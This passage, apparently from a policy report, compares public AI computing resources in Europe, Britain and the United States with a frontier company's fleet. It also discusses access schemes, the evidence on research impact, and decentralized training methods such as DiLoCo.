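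Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counts 30,324 GPUs in operation and 27,104 GH200s on the way, many of them for JUPITER in Germany. By November 2026, JUPITER was the world's fifth most powerful computer, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Since 2021, EuroHPC JU has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects across all sciences, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one server, which may hold several GPUs or none.

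The AI factories put small companies first. A start-up can request up to 50,000 free GPU-hours and get approval within four working days, according to LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland. Scientists apply through a different route, where review takes about a month, compared with four to six months for large projects outside AI. EuroHPC JU warns them that high demand may limit the time available on some machines. In return for access, users acknowledge the machine in their papers and submit a report at the end.

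Some awards are large. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes a competition in which four start-ups won €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. The chips were older, so the time was equivalent to roughly 3 million H100-hours. Such awards spread AI development to more companies, but they don't necessarily help universities.

### Public capacity and one company's

The next table compares public capacity with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Europe had 30,324 GPUs in operation, but most were AMD chips or A100s with 30–40% of an H100's rated speed, so all 30,324 were equivalent to about 13,000 H100s.

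| | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| AIRR with Zenith (rough estimate) | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Horizon, United States | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| EuroHPC JU, including the GH200s on order in 2025 | 40,000 | 2% |
| AIRR target for 2030 | 106,000 | 6% |
| One planned European gigafactory | 250,000 | 14% |

The Zenith estimate is six times Dawn's rated speed, assuming the sixfold increase is exact. The 2030 target of 420 AI-exaflops comes from *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker. The gigafactory figure assumes 100,000 Blackwell chips.

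In January 2025 the British government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed more than £1 billion to this, according to what was then the science ministry (DSIT, 2026). Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by its electrical power, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Britain could therefore meet its target and still fall further behind. Isambard-AI has already dropped from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in a year.

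Isambard-AI would need more than eight years to complete a training run like Grok 4's. The European machines in the table would together need over a year, even if they could work as one. A gigafactory could do it in about two months, which would make a 2025 frontier training run feasible for a public project for the first time. EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost €4–5 billion and says that public money alone will not be enough. Private partners will presumably want much of the computing time for products.

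### Whether access changes research

About two-fifths of AIRR's users told the evaluators that access had led to innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. But users have a reason to speak well of a free resource, and the survey cannot show what they would have done without it. They might have rented chips or chosen an equally good project that needed fewer.

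A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 for every £1 spent on an older shared machine, used mostly for sciences other than AI. Such figures can help a finance ministry choose between investments, but they are of little use for judging whether universities are catching up with companies, because a pound of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

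Britain's lotteries could provide much better evidence. When a lottery decides between two applications in the same tier, later differences in papers, citations or careers are more likely to come from the computing time than from the quality of the applicants. An evaluator could follow the winners and losers for a few years at little cost, and could also test whether computing time makes researchers more likely to stay at universities.

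NAIRR's pilot reached all 50 American states, and NSF's older sharing programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions. But Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of these national machines and used about three-quarters of the time. The average user at these universities therefore got roughly a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the concentration came from who applied and was accepted, rather than from the size of the awards.

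Strong universities also employ more people who need supercomputers, so a 71% share doesn't prove unfair treatment. But free machines alone have not moved research to weaker institutions, partly because applying takes time and staff. Allen and Taufer cite a $293 million federal call for AI projects in science whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened, which favours universities that already have proposal staff and partners. Britain gives preference to first-time users to correct this, though AIRR reached fewer than a third of the country's universities in its first stage.

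### One laboratory, many grants or bought access

Some advocates want a single public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets, petitioned in 2023 for an international facility with about 100,000 AI chips. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" that would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. Advocates argue that some questions need very large models, that the public should not have to rely on companies to answer them, and that if the money were split into thousands of small grants, no recipient could run the experiments required.

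The scaling evidence supports a shared laboratory for one kind of research, testing whether new training methods still work in very large models. But the laboratory would also need engineers, and frontier companies would bid for the same people. It would also concentrate decisions, since a single committee would choose most of the experiments. Its three-year budget would be less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

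Supporters of small grants can point out that the largest British award would cover 140 Gateway projects. Most published work on foundation models uses only a few GPUs, and differences in hardware explain very little of the variation in citations. Nobody knows in advance which unusual ideas will succeed, which is a reason to fund many of them. Allen and Taufer worry that American funding is moving away from many small grants. In the 2025 financial year, NSF's total funding held steady, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of proposals it funded dropped from 26% to 19%.

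Critics of both plans say that public money cannot keep pace. Official forecasts of demand seem to support them, though the British one is hard to believe. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that Britain already needs 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Supplying 33 billion hours would take 3.8 million H100s running all year, more than twice OpenAI's fleet. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours, about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or measure something else.

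Public computing has less need to keep pace with companies if the aim is independent research rather than a rival chatbot. The cost of running the same experiment falls every year, so researchers can still do more science on a new public machine than on its predecessor, even if it falls behind the companies' machines.

The remaining proposal is to buy researchers access to existing models. At $15 per million tokens, a Gateway grant worth $20,000 would buy about 1.3 billion tokens from a leading model. If the grant instead paid for running a 32-billion-parameter open model at a tenth of the chips' rated speed, it would produce about 55 billion. A historian reading old letters may prefer the leading model, while a researcher examining a model's internal calculations needs the weights. NAIRR can offer both because its partners include model developers as well as computing centres. In 2021 the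 AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, objected that a national resource built on companies' services would strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. Buying access does send public money to those companies, so the case for it is stronger for researchers who use AI as a tool than for those who study how to build it.

### Training across many owners' machines

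Researchers could also pool the chips they already have. In ordinary training, all the GPUs exchange their parameter changes after every step, which requires far faster links than the internet provides. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups average their results.

In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied up to 112 H100 GPUs at a time across three continents. The GPUs spent about 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States, and most of the remaining time waiting for data.

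Covenant-72B was the largest pre-training run of this kind when its developers described it in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with contributors free to join and leave. The developers compressed the data sent between machines, which cut the time the machines spent waiting to about 6% of the total. Groups that train apart also work from slightly outdated parameters, so they may learn less from the same computation, a loss that is less visible than waiting.

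The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Isambard-AI could do that much in three days, and a large British grant would cover it. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than a terabyte for this model, and each contributor supplied a server with eight of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips rather than a hobbyist's gaming cards. The method is therefore most useful to universities or small countries that each own a modest cluster and want to train a model together without building a new data centre.

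Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate machines, because each can generate attempts at problems and send back only the text. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model this way in 2025, starting from a model that Alibaba had pre-trained.
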